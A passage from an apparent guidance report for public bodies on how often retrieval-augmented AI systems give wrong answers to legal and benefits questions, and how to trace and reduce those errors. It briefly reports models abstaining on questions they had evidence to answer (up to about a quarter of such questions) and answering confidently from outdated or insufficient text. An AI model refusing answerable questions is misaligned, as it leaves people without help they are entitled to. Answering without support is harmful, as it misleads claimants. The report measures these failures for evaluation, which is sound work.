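GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But it answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters products, and their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Ask Practical Law AI matched the hallucination rate of Lexis+ AI largely because it gave no usable answer to most questions. A supplier that quotes a low hallucination rate should therefore also give the system's answer rate, the share of in-scope questions it answers.

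Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. Longer answers contain more statements that could be false. If Lexis+ AI had written as much as Westlaw at its own error rate per word, its 21% in the last column would have risen to about 31%. On this rough calculation, length accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two systems.

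Many of the errors were hard to spot. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, citing a real case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the law down. Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then suppressed the citation because Westlaw had flagged the case as bad law. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removed the citation that a reader would have needed to discover the error.

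### The suppliers' objections

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, left out the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the study had quoted an executive's claim that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" without mentioning that the claim was about the Westlaw tool. Both criticisms were fair, but once Thomson Reuters gave them access, the researchers found that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

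Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers actually ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study had included question types it rarely or never sees. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its data also pointed to a much lower error rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. Neither company published its data.

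The mix of questions can make a large difference to the error rate. Suppose a system gets 5% of simple questions wrong and 30% of hard ones. Its error rate will be 17.5% on a test where half the questions are hard, but 7.5% in use if only one in ten real questions is hard. Magesh and colleagues accept that they made their test difficult and that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use. Hard questions were appropriate because they wanted to find out whether RAG had eliminated hallucinations, as the advertising implied.

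Still, the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Hallucination rates were only slightly lower on general research questions than on those about a particular place or time. Removing the false-premise questions, which look like the least natural part of the test, would have made the results worse, because the tools were most accurate on them. The graders were lenient on these questions, though, and also accepted a reply that no relevant source existed. Thomson Reuters' 90% should be compared with Westlaw's 33% hallucination rate rather than its 42% accuracy, because the study also marked down refusals and missing citations. Nobody outside the company can explain the remaining gap, between about 10% and 33%, without its test questions.

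A different defence is that most errors do little harm. Writing as head of Westlaw product management, Dahn (2024) argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that lawyers will usually notice a wrong reference or a stray false statement when they read the sources, as they must do anyway. He says completely wrong answers are rare, and even at a 1% error rate users would need to check every answer. This argument is reasonable for a tool used by lawyers, but it counts against using the same tool with the public, because someone told that the income limit for housing benefit is 25,000 is unlikely to look up the regulations.

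The products have also changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, released that August, so its figures should not be applied to either. In April 2026, though, an American appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, although the cases in it were real. A single brief can't establish an error rate, but the Stanford team found the same kind of error two years earlier.

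### Unemployment insurance in fifty states

A newer test is closer to the work of a benefits agency. Each American state has its own rules on unemployment insurance, and lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months every year compiling a survey of them. LaborBench is a set of questions based on that survey, and *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions from it, such as whether Alabama may recover overpaid food benefits by deducting them from unemployment payments.

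The researchers tested survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis. The companies advertise that these tools can compare the law of all fifty states within minutes. The researchers also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped to build. For comparison, the table includes the best standard RAG system from an earlier study.

| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of the true "yes" answers it found |
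|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the survey | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The paper's abstract gives 70% for standard RAG, but its table of results gives 66%. On either figure, the commercial tools did worse than an ordinary system built by researchers. They may not have done much better than answering "no" every time. The published error counts imply that "yes" was the right answer to roughly 40% to 45% of the questions, so that strategy would have scored between 55% and 60%.

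The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw answered yes far too often, so a claimant using it might count on a right they don't have. On the question about food benefits, it was wrong to answer yes for 20 states, often because it had found a law that allowed deductions for something else, such as child support. Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules that did exist, so a claimant might never learn of a right they have.

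Part of the problem was how the tools accept questions. Westlaw allowed only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the explanation that the other systems received. When the researchers had Lexis+ AI search three states at a time instead of all of them at once, its answers to 12 of 24 questions changed, and its accuracy on those 24 rose from 66% to 83%. An institution should therefore test a product in the same mode that its staff or the public will use.

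STARA did better because its designers built it around the structure of statutes. It tracks where each provision sits in the code and attaches the definitions and cross-references it depends on. A keyword filter then removes provisions that look irrelevant, and a language model reads each remaining one. One question takes about four minutes per state, which might suit a policy team but is too slow for a person waiting for a reply on a website.

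#### Errors in the official answers

The official survey was incomplete. STARA appeared to have answered yes wrongly in 181 cases, but when Afane and colleagues checked each one against the state's code, they found that STARA was right in 135 of them and the survey had missed the provision. For example, the survey listed financial hardship as the only ground on which California may let people keep benefits paid to them by mistake. It missed provisions for cases where repayment would be unfair or where the employer had caused the error, so someone relying on the survey might have repaid money they could have kept.

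With these corrections, STARA's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. The 92% can't be fairly compared with the commercial tools' original scores, because the researchers did not correct those in the same way. They did check the tools' apparent false "yes" answers to three of the 40 types of question, and found that 3 of 8 from Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 from Westlaw were right. Full corrections would probably not help the commercial tools much, and could lower the score of Lexis+ AI, which would lose a mark wherever it had wrongly agreed with the survey that a provision did not exist.

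Even the 92% is uncertain. Some of the people who checked STARA's answers had helped create it, and nobody systematically rechecked the questions where STARA's answer and the survey's were both no. But anyone can verify the basic finding by looking up the provisions. If experienced government lawyers missed at least 135 provisions in 1,647 answers, a small team writing reference answers for a public body's own test will also make mistakes. The team should recheck any reference answer that conflicts with a source cited by the system.

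### Data protection and civil law

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examines how errors vary with the question and the person asking. The researchers used 149 English questions on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and 168 French questions on Luxembourg's civil code. They compared eight systems, pairing each of two retrievers with each of four generators. One retriever, BM25, matches words, and the other, E5, compares embeddings.

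An answer counted as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support at least one of its claims. The best system overall was GPT-5 with BM25, which hallucinated in 20.1% of answers on the GDPR and 8.3% on the civil code. The worst combinations used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and reached 48.3% and 45.8%.

Counted by claim, the rates look far lower. Only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims on the GDPR were hallucinations in that set-up, but its answers contained about 18 claims each. If errors occur independently, the share of answers with at least one error is

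$$1-(1-c)^n$$

where c is the share of claims that are wrong and n is the number of claims in an answer. For c = 0.015 and n = 18, this gives 24%, close to the 20.1% that Das and colleagues measured. On the civil code, answers averaged 7.5 claims with an error rate of 1.2%, which gives 8.7%, compared with 8.3% measured. Most of the difference between the two laws thus comes from the length of the answers. A public body might be able to reduce its own error rate by having the system write less, provided that it doesn't cut the exceptions.

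The small models did worse even though they generally made fewer claims per answer, so longer answers don't explain the difference. Newer models were not always better. With the E5 retriever, GPT-5 hallucinated in 36.2% of answers on the GDPR, compared with 20.1% for GPT-4.

Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate, which counts only claims that the evidence contradicts. For some systems, this stricter rate is higher than the ordinary rate, which should be impossible if both come from the same checks. The paper does not explain this, so the stricter rate is not a safe basis for choosing a system.

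#### The type of question and user

The main set of questions contained only 13 with a false premise, too few to support a conclusion. A legal expert outside the team therefore wrote 142 new questions, half on each law, including many more with false premises. Das and colleagues ran six of the eight systems on these. On the GDPR, all six hallucinated more on false-premise questions than on any other type. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated on 30.8% of them, compared with 15.6% of general questions. The pattern was less consistent on the civil code.

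This appears to contradict Magesh and colleagues, who found that the tools they tested were most accurate on questions with false premises. The Stanford grading was lenient, which explains part of the difference. The premises may also differ in plausibility. A theft of sunlight sounds absurd, while a GDPR question asks how organisations should submit their assessments to a public register, which sounds like something the law might require. False premises in questions from the public will mostly be plausible, such as a belief that the old income limit still applies.

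The new questions only partly confirm the earlier results, although Das and colleagues conclude that they do so. Llama-3.1-8B was still generally the weakest model. But GPT-5 with BM25, which had the lowest rate of any system on the first set of civil code questions, rose from 8.3% to 33.8% on the new ones, level with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with E5 did best on the new questions, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. A team that had picked its system using the first set of questions would have chosen badly for the second.

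The main set also divides questions among legal experts, civil officers and citizens. Some weaker systems did worse on questions from people without legal expertise, which the paper concludes are especially hard. Llama-3.1-8B with BM25, for example, hallucinated on 80.0% of the citizens' questions about the civil code and 26.2% of the experts'. GPT-5 did worse on the experts' questions, with hallucination rates of 11.7% to 38.5%, compared with 5.7% or lower on the citizens' questions for both laws and both retrievers.

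This is encouraging for public services, but the citizens' questions were mostly requests for a single fact, such as the age at which a child can consent to the use of personal data. In practice, people may describe a situation without naming the benefit they need, or leave out a relevant fact, such as being a carer.

### When the model already has the right text

A wrong answer can come from poor retrieval or from a model misreading good passages. Giving the model the right text removes the first cause. In the *CORTEX* test, GPT-5.4 still got about 4% of questions wrong when given the two documents it needed.

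STARA's errors give a similar figure. After the corrections, Afane and colleagues attributed 44 of its false "yes" answers to misreading a provision, or just under 3% of all the questions. Many of these involved rules that were still printed in the code but no longer applied. In one, STARA treated a Michigan benefits formula as current, even though the text given to the model included the date showing that it covers only claims from before October 2000. STARA also missed 69 provisions, mostly, it seems, because the keyword filter removed them before the model could read them.

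In weaker products, misreading sources can be a bigger problem than failing to find them. Magesh and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and failure to find the best sources in 20%. For Lexis+ AI, the figures were 28% and 47%. An error could have more than one cause. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. Even with perfect search, an institution can expect a recent model to answer a few questions in every hundred incorrectly.

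### Which error rate to expect

The table lists the main results, including the medical studies by Kim and colleagues (the large mixed collection) and Vollmer and colleagues (the single guideline). The dates are years of publication, except for the Stanford study, which ran in 2024.

| Domain | Date | System | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law, hard questions | 2024 | Lexis+ AI | A false statement, or a false claim that a source supports one | 17% |
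| US law, hard questions | 2024 | Ask Practical Law AI | As above | 17% |
| US law, hard questions | 2024 | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | As above | 33% |
| US unemployment insurance | 2026 | STARA | A wrong yes or no | 17%, or 8% after corrections |
| US unemployment insurance | 2026 | Standard RAG | As above | 34% |
| US unemployment insurance | 2026 | Lexis+ AI | As above | 36% |
| US unemployment insurance | 2026 | Westlaw AI | As above | 42% |
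| GDPR | 2026 | GPT-5 with BM25 | At least one unsupported or contradicted claim | 20%, or 23% on the expert's new questions |
| Luxembourg civil code | 2026 | GPT-5 with BM25 | As above | 8%, or 34% on the expert's new questions |
| Medicine, large mixed collection | 2025 | GPT-4o | At least one factual error | 38% |
| Medicine, one guideline | 2026 | Average of five models | A hallucination, according to an automated grader | 4% |
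| Obscure documents, right ones supplied | 2026 | GPT-5.4 | A wrong answer | 4% |

The lowest error rates come from tests in which the system had little to search or already had the right text. Most of the higher rates come from tests with large collections, deliberately hard questions or weak products. The rates also depend on how each test defines an error. A guess has a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, while a long answer about the GDPR fails if one of its 18 claims lacks support. The rates of 17% for Ask Practical Law AI and 42% for Westlaw AI, both Thomson Reuters products, are almost no help in judging which is better, because one test counted refusals as harmless and the other required a yes or a no.

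A public body with a small, current corpus and a recent model has advantages that most of these systems lacked. For straightforward questions that its documents answer, it can reasonably expect errors in 5% to 10% of answers. This is a judgement based on the 4% and 8% results, since none of the studies tested such a service. For questions that contain a plausible false premise or depend on an exception on another page, an error rate of 20% to 30% would not be surprising. The overall rate depends on the mix of questions. If a quarter are of the harder kind, with an error rate of 25%, and the rest have a rate of 6%, about 11% of all answers will contain an error, or about 1,100 a month for a service that answers 10,000 questions a month.

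The models in the table are no longer the newest, and a better one may lower these rates. But the rate on the civil code rose from 8% to 34% when only the questions changed and the model, retriever and law stayed the same. A supplier's or published figure is therefore at most a starting point until the institution has tested the system on its own users' questions.

Most of these rates also don't count omissions. Das and colleagues checked only the claims an answer made, so they, like the Stanford graders, would have passed the reply that misled the carer.

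## Finding where the errors arise and reducing them

An error rate shows how often a system fails but not what to repair. A wrong income limit can come from an outdated page, a failed search or a misread table, and a better language model would fix only the misread table.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

When the system gets a test question wrong, staff should first check whether the corpus has a current document that contains the answer. If it does, they check whether the retriever passed the relevant text to the generator. If the retriever did, the generator probably made the error, and staff can confirm this by pasting only the right passages into the prompt and asking again. Staff need a log of the passages given to the generator for each answer, so a contract with a supplier should require one.

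A rough formula shows how failures at these stages combine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx P(\text{document in corpus}) \times P(\text{retrieved, given present}) \times P(\text{answered correctly, given retrieved})$$

Suppose the corpus covers 95% of questions, the retriever finds the right text for 90% of those, and the generator then answers 95% of the remaining questions correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81%, although no single stage is below 90%. Improving the generator from 95% to 99% would raise overall accuracy to 85%. Improving retrieval from 90% to 97% instead would raise it to 88%, because retrieval had more errors to fix.

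The formula assumes that the generator never answers correctly without the right text, but it can sometimes answer from its training. In this example, 14.5% of questions reach the generator without the right text. If it answered 11.8% of those correctly, as Lewis and colleagues' system did, accuracy would rise by a little under 2 percentage points.

How the system handles the remaining questions in that 14.5% matters more. If it abstains on all of them, users get wrong answers to about 4% of their questions, but if it answers 40% of those remaining questions wrongly, the figure rises to about 10%.

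The table follows the housing benefit question through the system.

| What went wrong | What the user may see | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The document is missing or superseded | "The limit is 25,000", with a link to last year's page | Search the corpus for the current page and for old versions |
| Splitting separated a rule from its exception | "The limit is 30,000", with nothing about carers | Read the stored passages on both sides of the split |
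| The retriever chose similar text from the wrong place or date | Another region's limit | Compare each passage's title and date with the question |
| Distracting passages crowded out the right one | A figure from a neighbouring benefit | Ask again with only the right passage |
| The generator answered from its training | A figure that is in none of the passages | Change the figure in a test copy of the page and ask again |
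| The question was ambiguous or had a false premise | "The limit rose to 40,000 in April" | Add the missing fact, or correct the premise, and ask again |
| The generator left out a threshold | "Yes, you can claim" | Compare the answer with a list of facts it must contain |

### Missing and superseded documents

A gap in the corpus is easy to overlook because a search by similarity always returns something. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used a corpus of one web page collected for each of 1,000 trivia questions, and 18 of the pages did not contain the answer. A government website is not assembled question by question, so it will probably have more gaps. Staff can find them by taking questions from the call centre and looking for a page that answers each one. If there is no such page, someone has to write it.

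A superseded page is more dangerous than a missing one, because telling the model to abstain hardly helps. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models general-knowledge questions with five passages each, and told them to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When software had edited a false answer into one passage, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false answer and only 3% were correct. Last year's housing benefit page has the same effect, because it appears to answer the question.

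Setiawan also tried a conflict check, in which the model answered a second time without any passages and the system abstained if the model confidently gave a different answer. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected many correct answers. For rules that change, the check could be worse than no check. The model may well remember last year's limit of 25,000, and the check would then block the correct 30,000 and accept the old figure. A version that used a second model to compare the passages with the remembered answer kept more of the correct answers, but it failed when the remembered answer matched the misleading passage.

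The dependable remedy is to remove old pages. If staff still need them, for example to handle last year's claims, they can label each document with its dates in force, its territory and the body that issued it. The system can then exclude documents that don't apply before it compares embeddings, as Prior and colleagues did with dates. There seems to be little published evidence on how much these filters help on their own, but the mechanism is sound because an excluded page can't reach the generator. Labelling takes work, and a wrong label can hide a correct page without warning.

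### Keeping rules and exceptions together

Splitting documents along their own structure works best for legislation. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) compared several ways of splitting Germany's civil code. Splitting by section or subsection did best at getting the right provision into the top ten results, while splitting at a fixed length routinely separated conditions from their consequences. Grouping provisions by theme has a different weakness, because a rule and its exception can share a theme but differ in the detail that decides a case. *StrucChunk* (2026) also reports large gains from following the structure of legal documents, but its figures need checking because the question counts for its five collections add up to 6,009, not the stated 5,256.

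Nagarajan, Kumar and Santhiappan (2025), in *PolicyBot*, found that splitting text by meaning worked better than splitting it into fixed lengths, and they chose it for a system that answers questions about policy documents. But they ran the comparison on Wikipedia articles joined end to end, where a change of subject marks an obvious place to split. For a public body, splitting its web pages at their headings is an easy and sensible way to start.

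Splitting documents into passages also removes information about where each passage came from. Juhasz, Dutia and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents*, had experts judge whether passages from climate laws were relevant to a question, but some passages were impossible to judge out of context. For example, a sentence beginning "the minister is responsible for" is useless unless the reader knows which minister, and a passage on adapting to climate change may not name the country.

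Restoring the title and section headings to each passage seems to help. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested this with 38 questions that referred to a research paper by its author or a few words of its title. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.04 to 0.09 for four models and fell by 0.04 for a fifth. The sample is small, but the change requires only a slightly longer prompt.

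When the exception is on another page, as it is for carers, the retriever has to find both pages, which is much harder than finding one. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for the answers to questions that each depended on two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. A retrieval score should therefore count a success only when the retriever finds every necessary passage. A team that counts any relevant passage as a success could record 82% for a system that often misses the exception.

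Editors can mark one page as an exception to another, so that the system adds the carers page whenever the retriever selects the page with the income limit. STARA does something similar with cross-references in statutes. Unlike academic researchers, a public body can also edit its source documents, so an even simpler solution is to rewrite the main page to give the limit and the exception in the same sentence.

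### Choosing among similar passages

Official documents often share standard wording, which makes retrievers more likely to pick the wrong one. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) found that retrievers frequently took passages from the wrong document. One of its collections held 362 nearly identical non-disclosure agreements. Regional versions of a housing benefit would cause the same problem. Labelling each version with its territory solves this if the system has the user's location. Otherwise, the system has to ask where the user lives.

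Combining keyword search with embeddings can also help, because the two methods miss different things. Keyword search finds form numbers and exact legal terms, while embeddings match "looking after my mum" to "carers". Juhasz and colleagues combined them by adding the scores:

$$\text{score}(q,p) = 0.2 \times \text{BM25}(q,p) + q \cdot p$$

BM25 is the keyword score, and the last term measures how similar the embeddings of the question and the passage are. Suppose someone asks about form HB7. A passage that mentions HB7 has a keyword score of 6 and an embedding score of 0.60, while a general page about forms has scores of 1 and 0.75. Embeddings alone would rank the general page first, but the combined scores are 1.80 for the HB7 passage and 0.95 for the general page. Each team should tune the keyword weight, set to 0.2 here, on its own questions.

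The evidence for combining the methods is mostly indirect. Neither method performed best in all of Das and colleagues' tests, so using both is a reasonable precaution. Re-ranking the combined results may also help, but Maharjan and Yadav's ten questions were too few to show how much.

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but it also brings in more distractions. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *VELD-QA*, using questions about PDF documents, many of them long. Their best retriever found 88% of the necessary pages when it returned three pages and 96% when it returned ten.

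Extra pages hurt some models more than others. With three retrieved pages, the Gemini 2.5 models did much worse than with only the right pages, even when all the right ones were among the three. They often cited the correct page but took the wrong figure from it. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost little accuracy when the three included all the right pages, and most of their losses came from questions where a necessary page was missing. An institution with a strong model can therefore give it more text, but one with a weaker model should filter out irrelevant passages, as Kim and colleagues did for medical questions.

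### When the passages do not settle the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages that are only related to a question from passages that are sufficient, meaning they contain the information needed for a plausible answer. Checking this doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can do it with live questions. If someone asks about the income limit for housing benefit, a page about filling in the form is related but not sufficient. Two pages that give different limits and no dates are also insufficient, because nothing shows which limit applies.

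The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions and their passages as sufficient or insufficient, and compared how models responded to each kind.

| Model | Passages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
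| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Retrieved text seems to encourage models to answer. In another of the tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is welcome, because the documents often supplied the answer. It is harmful when the documents were related to the question but didn't answer it, and the model answered anyway.

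#### Tests on newer models

These models date from 2024, but the problem has persisted. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 openly available models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions. The more cautious ones tended to refuse questions that the passages did answer, in one case 29.7% of them.

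Commercial systems vary just as much. To test three products, do Rosario and colleagues used the 18 trivia questions whose pages lacked the answer and asked each question three times. OpenAI's system answered 22% of the time, Google's 98% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai and 18 questions is a small sample, but the gap between Google's system and the other two is too wide to be due to chance. Across all 1,000 questions, each product was right on 97% to 98% of those it answered, so the difference would not have shown up in ordinary accuracy figures.

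Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, got much better results from a single instruction. Each question had three parts, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the applicant needs and whether their grades are high enough. The reference material usually covered only some of the parts. Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Telling the models to answer only from the material, and to point out any part it did not cover, cut these rates to 0% and 6%. With the instruction, Llama also declined to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

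The instruction probably worked well because the gaps were clear. In many of Chen and colleagues' questions, by contrast, the passages named the right people and places but lacked only one necessary fact. Google's system also had an instruction to decline, yet it answered 53 times out of 54. An institution should include such an instruction, which takes almost no effort to add, and test it with passages that nearly answer the question.

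#### Adding a separate check

A separate program can judge whether the passages are sufficient before the generator writes anything. Chen and colleagues built one that takes about 37 milliseconds per question on a single graphics processor. It checks whether the passages cover each part of the question and whether any of them contains an answer, and a small language model then judges them together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient case, the program scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing. It is useful but far from reliable, since it still gets about one comparison in six wrong.

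Joren and colleagues combined a check of whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and had the system decline to answer when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. Compared with using confidence alone to decline the same share of questions, this raised the share of answers that were right by up to about 10 percentage points, though it made no difference on one set of hard questions. Raising the threshold prevents more wrong answers but also loses some right ones, so where to set it depends on how serious each kind of failure is.

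Training the generator to abstain is less promising. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know". On one set of questions, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to about 2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Models can also improve in general without getting better at abstaining. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a study in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average.

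Models can also be too cautious. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models abstained even when they had enough evidence to answer. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the highest rate, a public service would turn away about a quarter of the people it could have helped and send them to the phone line.

None of these checks will detect an outdated page. Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficient context so that it can include passages with a wrong answer, so last year's page is sufficient context for the answer "25,000".

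### When the generator departs from the text

A strong model may answer from its training even when the prompt contains relevant documents. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports this behavior in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they answered scientific questions and many of the supplied passages were irrelevant. GPT-5.5 identified the relevant documents well, but the details of its answers usually came from outside them. Both models still scored higher on the official leaderboard than the team's own system, which abstained when the passages lacked the answer.

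It is riskiest for a model to answer from its training when the retrieved text contradicts what it learned, as happens whenever a rule changes. Banerjee and colleagues hid two facts in a long text and asked questions that depended on them. When one of the facts contradicted general knowledge, accuracy fell from 79% to 72% for GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still gave mostly correct answers. To test this, staff can change the income limit from 30,000 to 31,750 in a private copy of the page. If the system still answers 30,000, it isn't using the page.

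Asking the model to cite the lines that support its answer may help it stick to the text. With very long documents, a prompt that asked for citations raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points but did not help GPT-OSS-120B. The prompt also told the models to use only the text and allowed them to abstain, so the citations may not account for the whole gain.

#### Lost thresholds and qualifiers

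Once models stick to the text, most of the remaining errors are smaller. In Mohammadi's test, the models often turned a qualified statement into a flat one. For example, the source material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, which became "the score needed is 6.5". An automated grader found unsupported additions of this kind in 2% of the covered parts for Claude and 8% for Llama, but a stronger grader put the rates at 17% and 19%. In an answer about a benefit, dropping "usually" or "unless" could affect whether somebody applies.

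Tables cause similar problems, and official thresholds are often in tables. Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right PDF pages and then added hand-typed text versions of the tables. Its accuracy on questions about tables rose by 13.2 points. For tables in financial reports, it rose from 27.7% to 68.5%. These gains are upper limits, because the researchers supplied only the tables each question needed. But a public body often has the original spreadsheet behind a PDF and can add it to the corpus with little effort.

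#### Checking claims with a second model

Haque and colleagues' system divides each answer into separate claims and scores them against the retrieved documents. If the score is too low, it searches again or returns an apology. Its groundedness scores on factual questions were between 78.8% and 86.4%, so checking did not remove every unsupported statement. Checking also adds at least one model call to each answer. Small specialised checkers reduce the expense, and Haque and colleagues cite one, MiniCheck, that matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

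A claim checker can't find what an answer leaves out, such as the exception for carers. For common topics, staff can write a short list of facts that every answer must contain, and have a second model check each answer against it. Somebody has to update the lists whenever the rules change.

### Ambiguous questions and false premises

People without a lawyer often leave out important facts, bury them in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Lou and Shin argue that tests of legal AI miss these problems because experts have already tidied the questions. They cite a study in which models silently assumed a value for a missing fact 41.1% of the time. A grounded system may likewise assume that a user who doesn't mention being a carer isn't one.

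The system could ask whether the user looks after a disabled relative, or it could give both answers. There is little evidence on how much clarifying questions improve accuracy, and each one makes the conversation longer. When a rule has only one or two exceptions, it is simpler to state them: "The limit is 30,000, but it does not apply if you are a carer." When the answer depends on age, region, household and immigration status, asking is better because a list of every combination would be unreadable. Testers can check the behaviour by removing one decisive fact from a question and seeing whether the system asks for it, covers both cases or guesses.

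False premises are harder to deal with because documents rarely mention things that did not happen. For example, no page will state that the housing benefit limit never rose to 40,000. Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching. An institution can also add a page that lists the limit for each year, so that the retriever can find evidence against the premise. Instructing the model to check the question's assumptions against the passages takes little work, but the instruction needs testing with false premises that members of the public would plausibly believe.

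### Reading whole documents and searching repeatedly

Models can now take in very long documents, so they might not need a search to select passages first. Sourati and colleagues compared three approaches on 1,452 questions. The table shows the accuracy of each approach in percent, with half a point for a partly correct answer.

| Model | Only the right pages | Three retrieved pages | Whole document |
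|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |

Reading the whole document recovered more than half of the accuracy Claude Opus 5.5 lost through imperfect retrieval, and a little over a third for GPT-6 Astra, but it made the two weaker models less accurate. It also requires far more reading, since the documents for the table and page-layout questions averaged 102 pages in the full collection, about 34 times as much as three pages. For the longer documents, the models worked through batches of pages and then combined their findings.

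Banerjee and colleagues found a larger advantage for reading whole articles on their news questions. GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly from a set of whole articles and 60% from ten retrieved passages. But the researchers had made sure the set included every article needed to answer the questions, while the retriever had to search all 609. When both methods used the same 11 research papers, reading whole papers scored only 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the best passage method on a scale from 0 to 1.

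Guidance pages are much shorter than these documents, so a public body's system can retrieve the relevant pages and give the generator each one in full instead of a few paragraphs. The generator then receives any exceptions on those pages, with little extra text to process, but the retriever still has to find the separate page for carers.

Another option is an agent, a system in which the model decides what to search for next and continues until it has enough information. Sourati and colleagues ran six systems more elaborate than simple retrieval, several of them agents, with GPT-5.4. Simple retrieval of three pages scored 74.4%. The best of the six, SimpleDoc, scored 77.9%, a gain of 3.5 points (95% interval 1.4 to 5.7). Another gained about 2 points, and two showed no reliable gain. The other two did worse than simple retrieval, one by 12.9 points. The gains were mostly on questions about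 tables, and the extra steps made answers much more expensive.

Agents may help more with questions that need facts from several documents, since *CORTEX* found some benefit from repeated searches. For a public service, it makes sense to search once for every question and search again only when a check shows that the passages are insufficient. Most users then get a quick answer, and only the questions that need more searches take extra time and computation.

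## Building the test set and scoring answers

To tell whether a repair worked, a team must run the same questions before and after it and score both sets of answers the same way. People who know the rules, rather than the developers, should write the questions and reference answers, and they should start early.

### Defining the scope and the users

The team first writes down who will use the system, what they may ask about and which pages it may answer from. An assistant for caseworkers needs different test questions from one for the public, because caseworkers know the form numbers and official terms. Deciding early which subjects are out of scope also avoids later arguments about whether the system should have answered.

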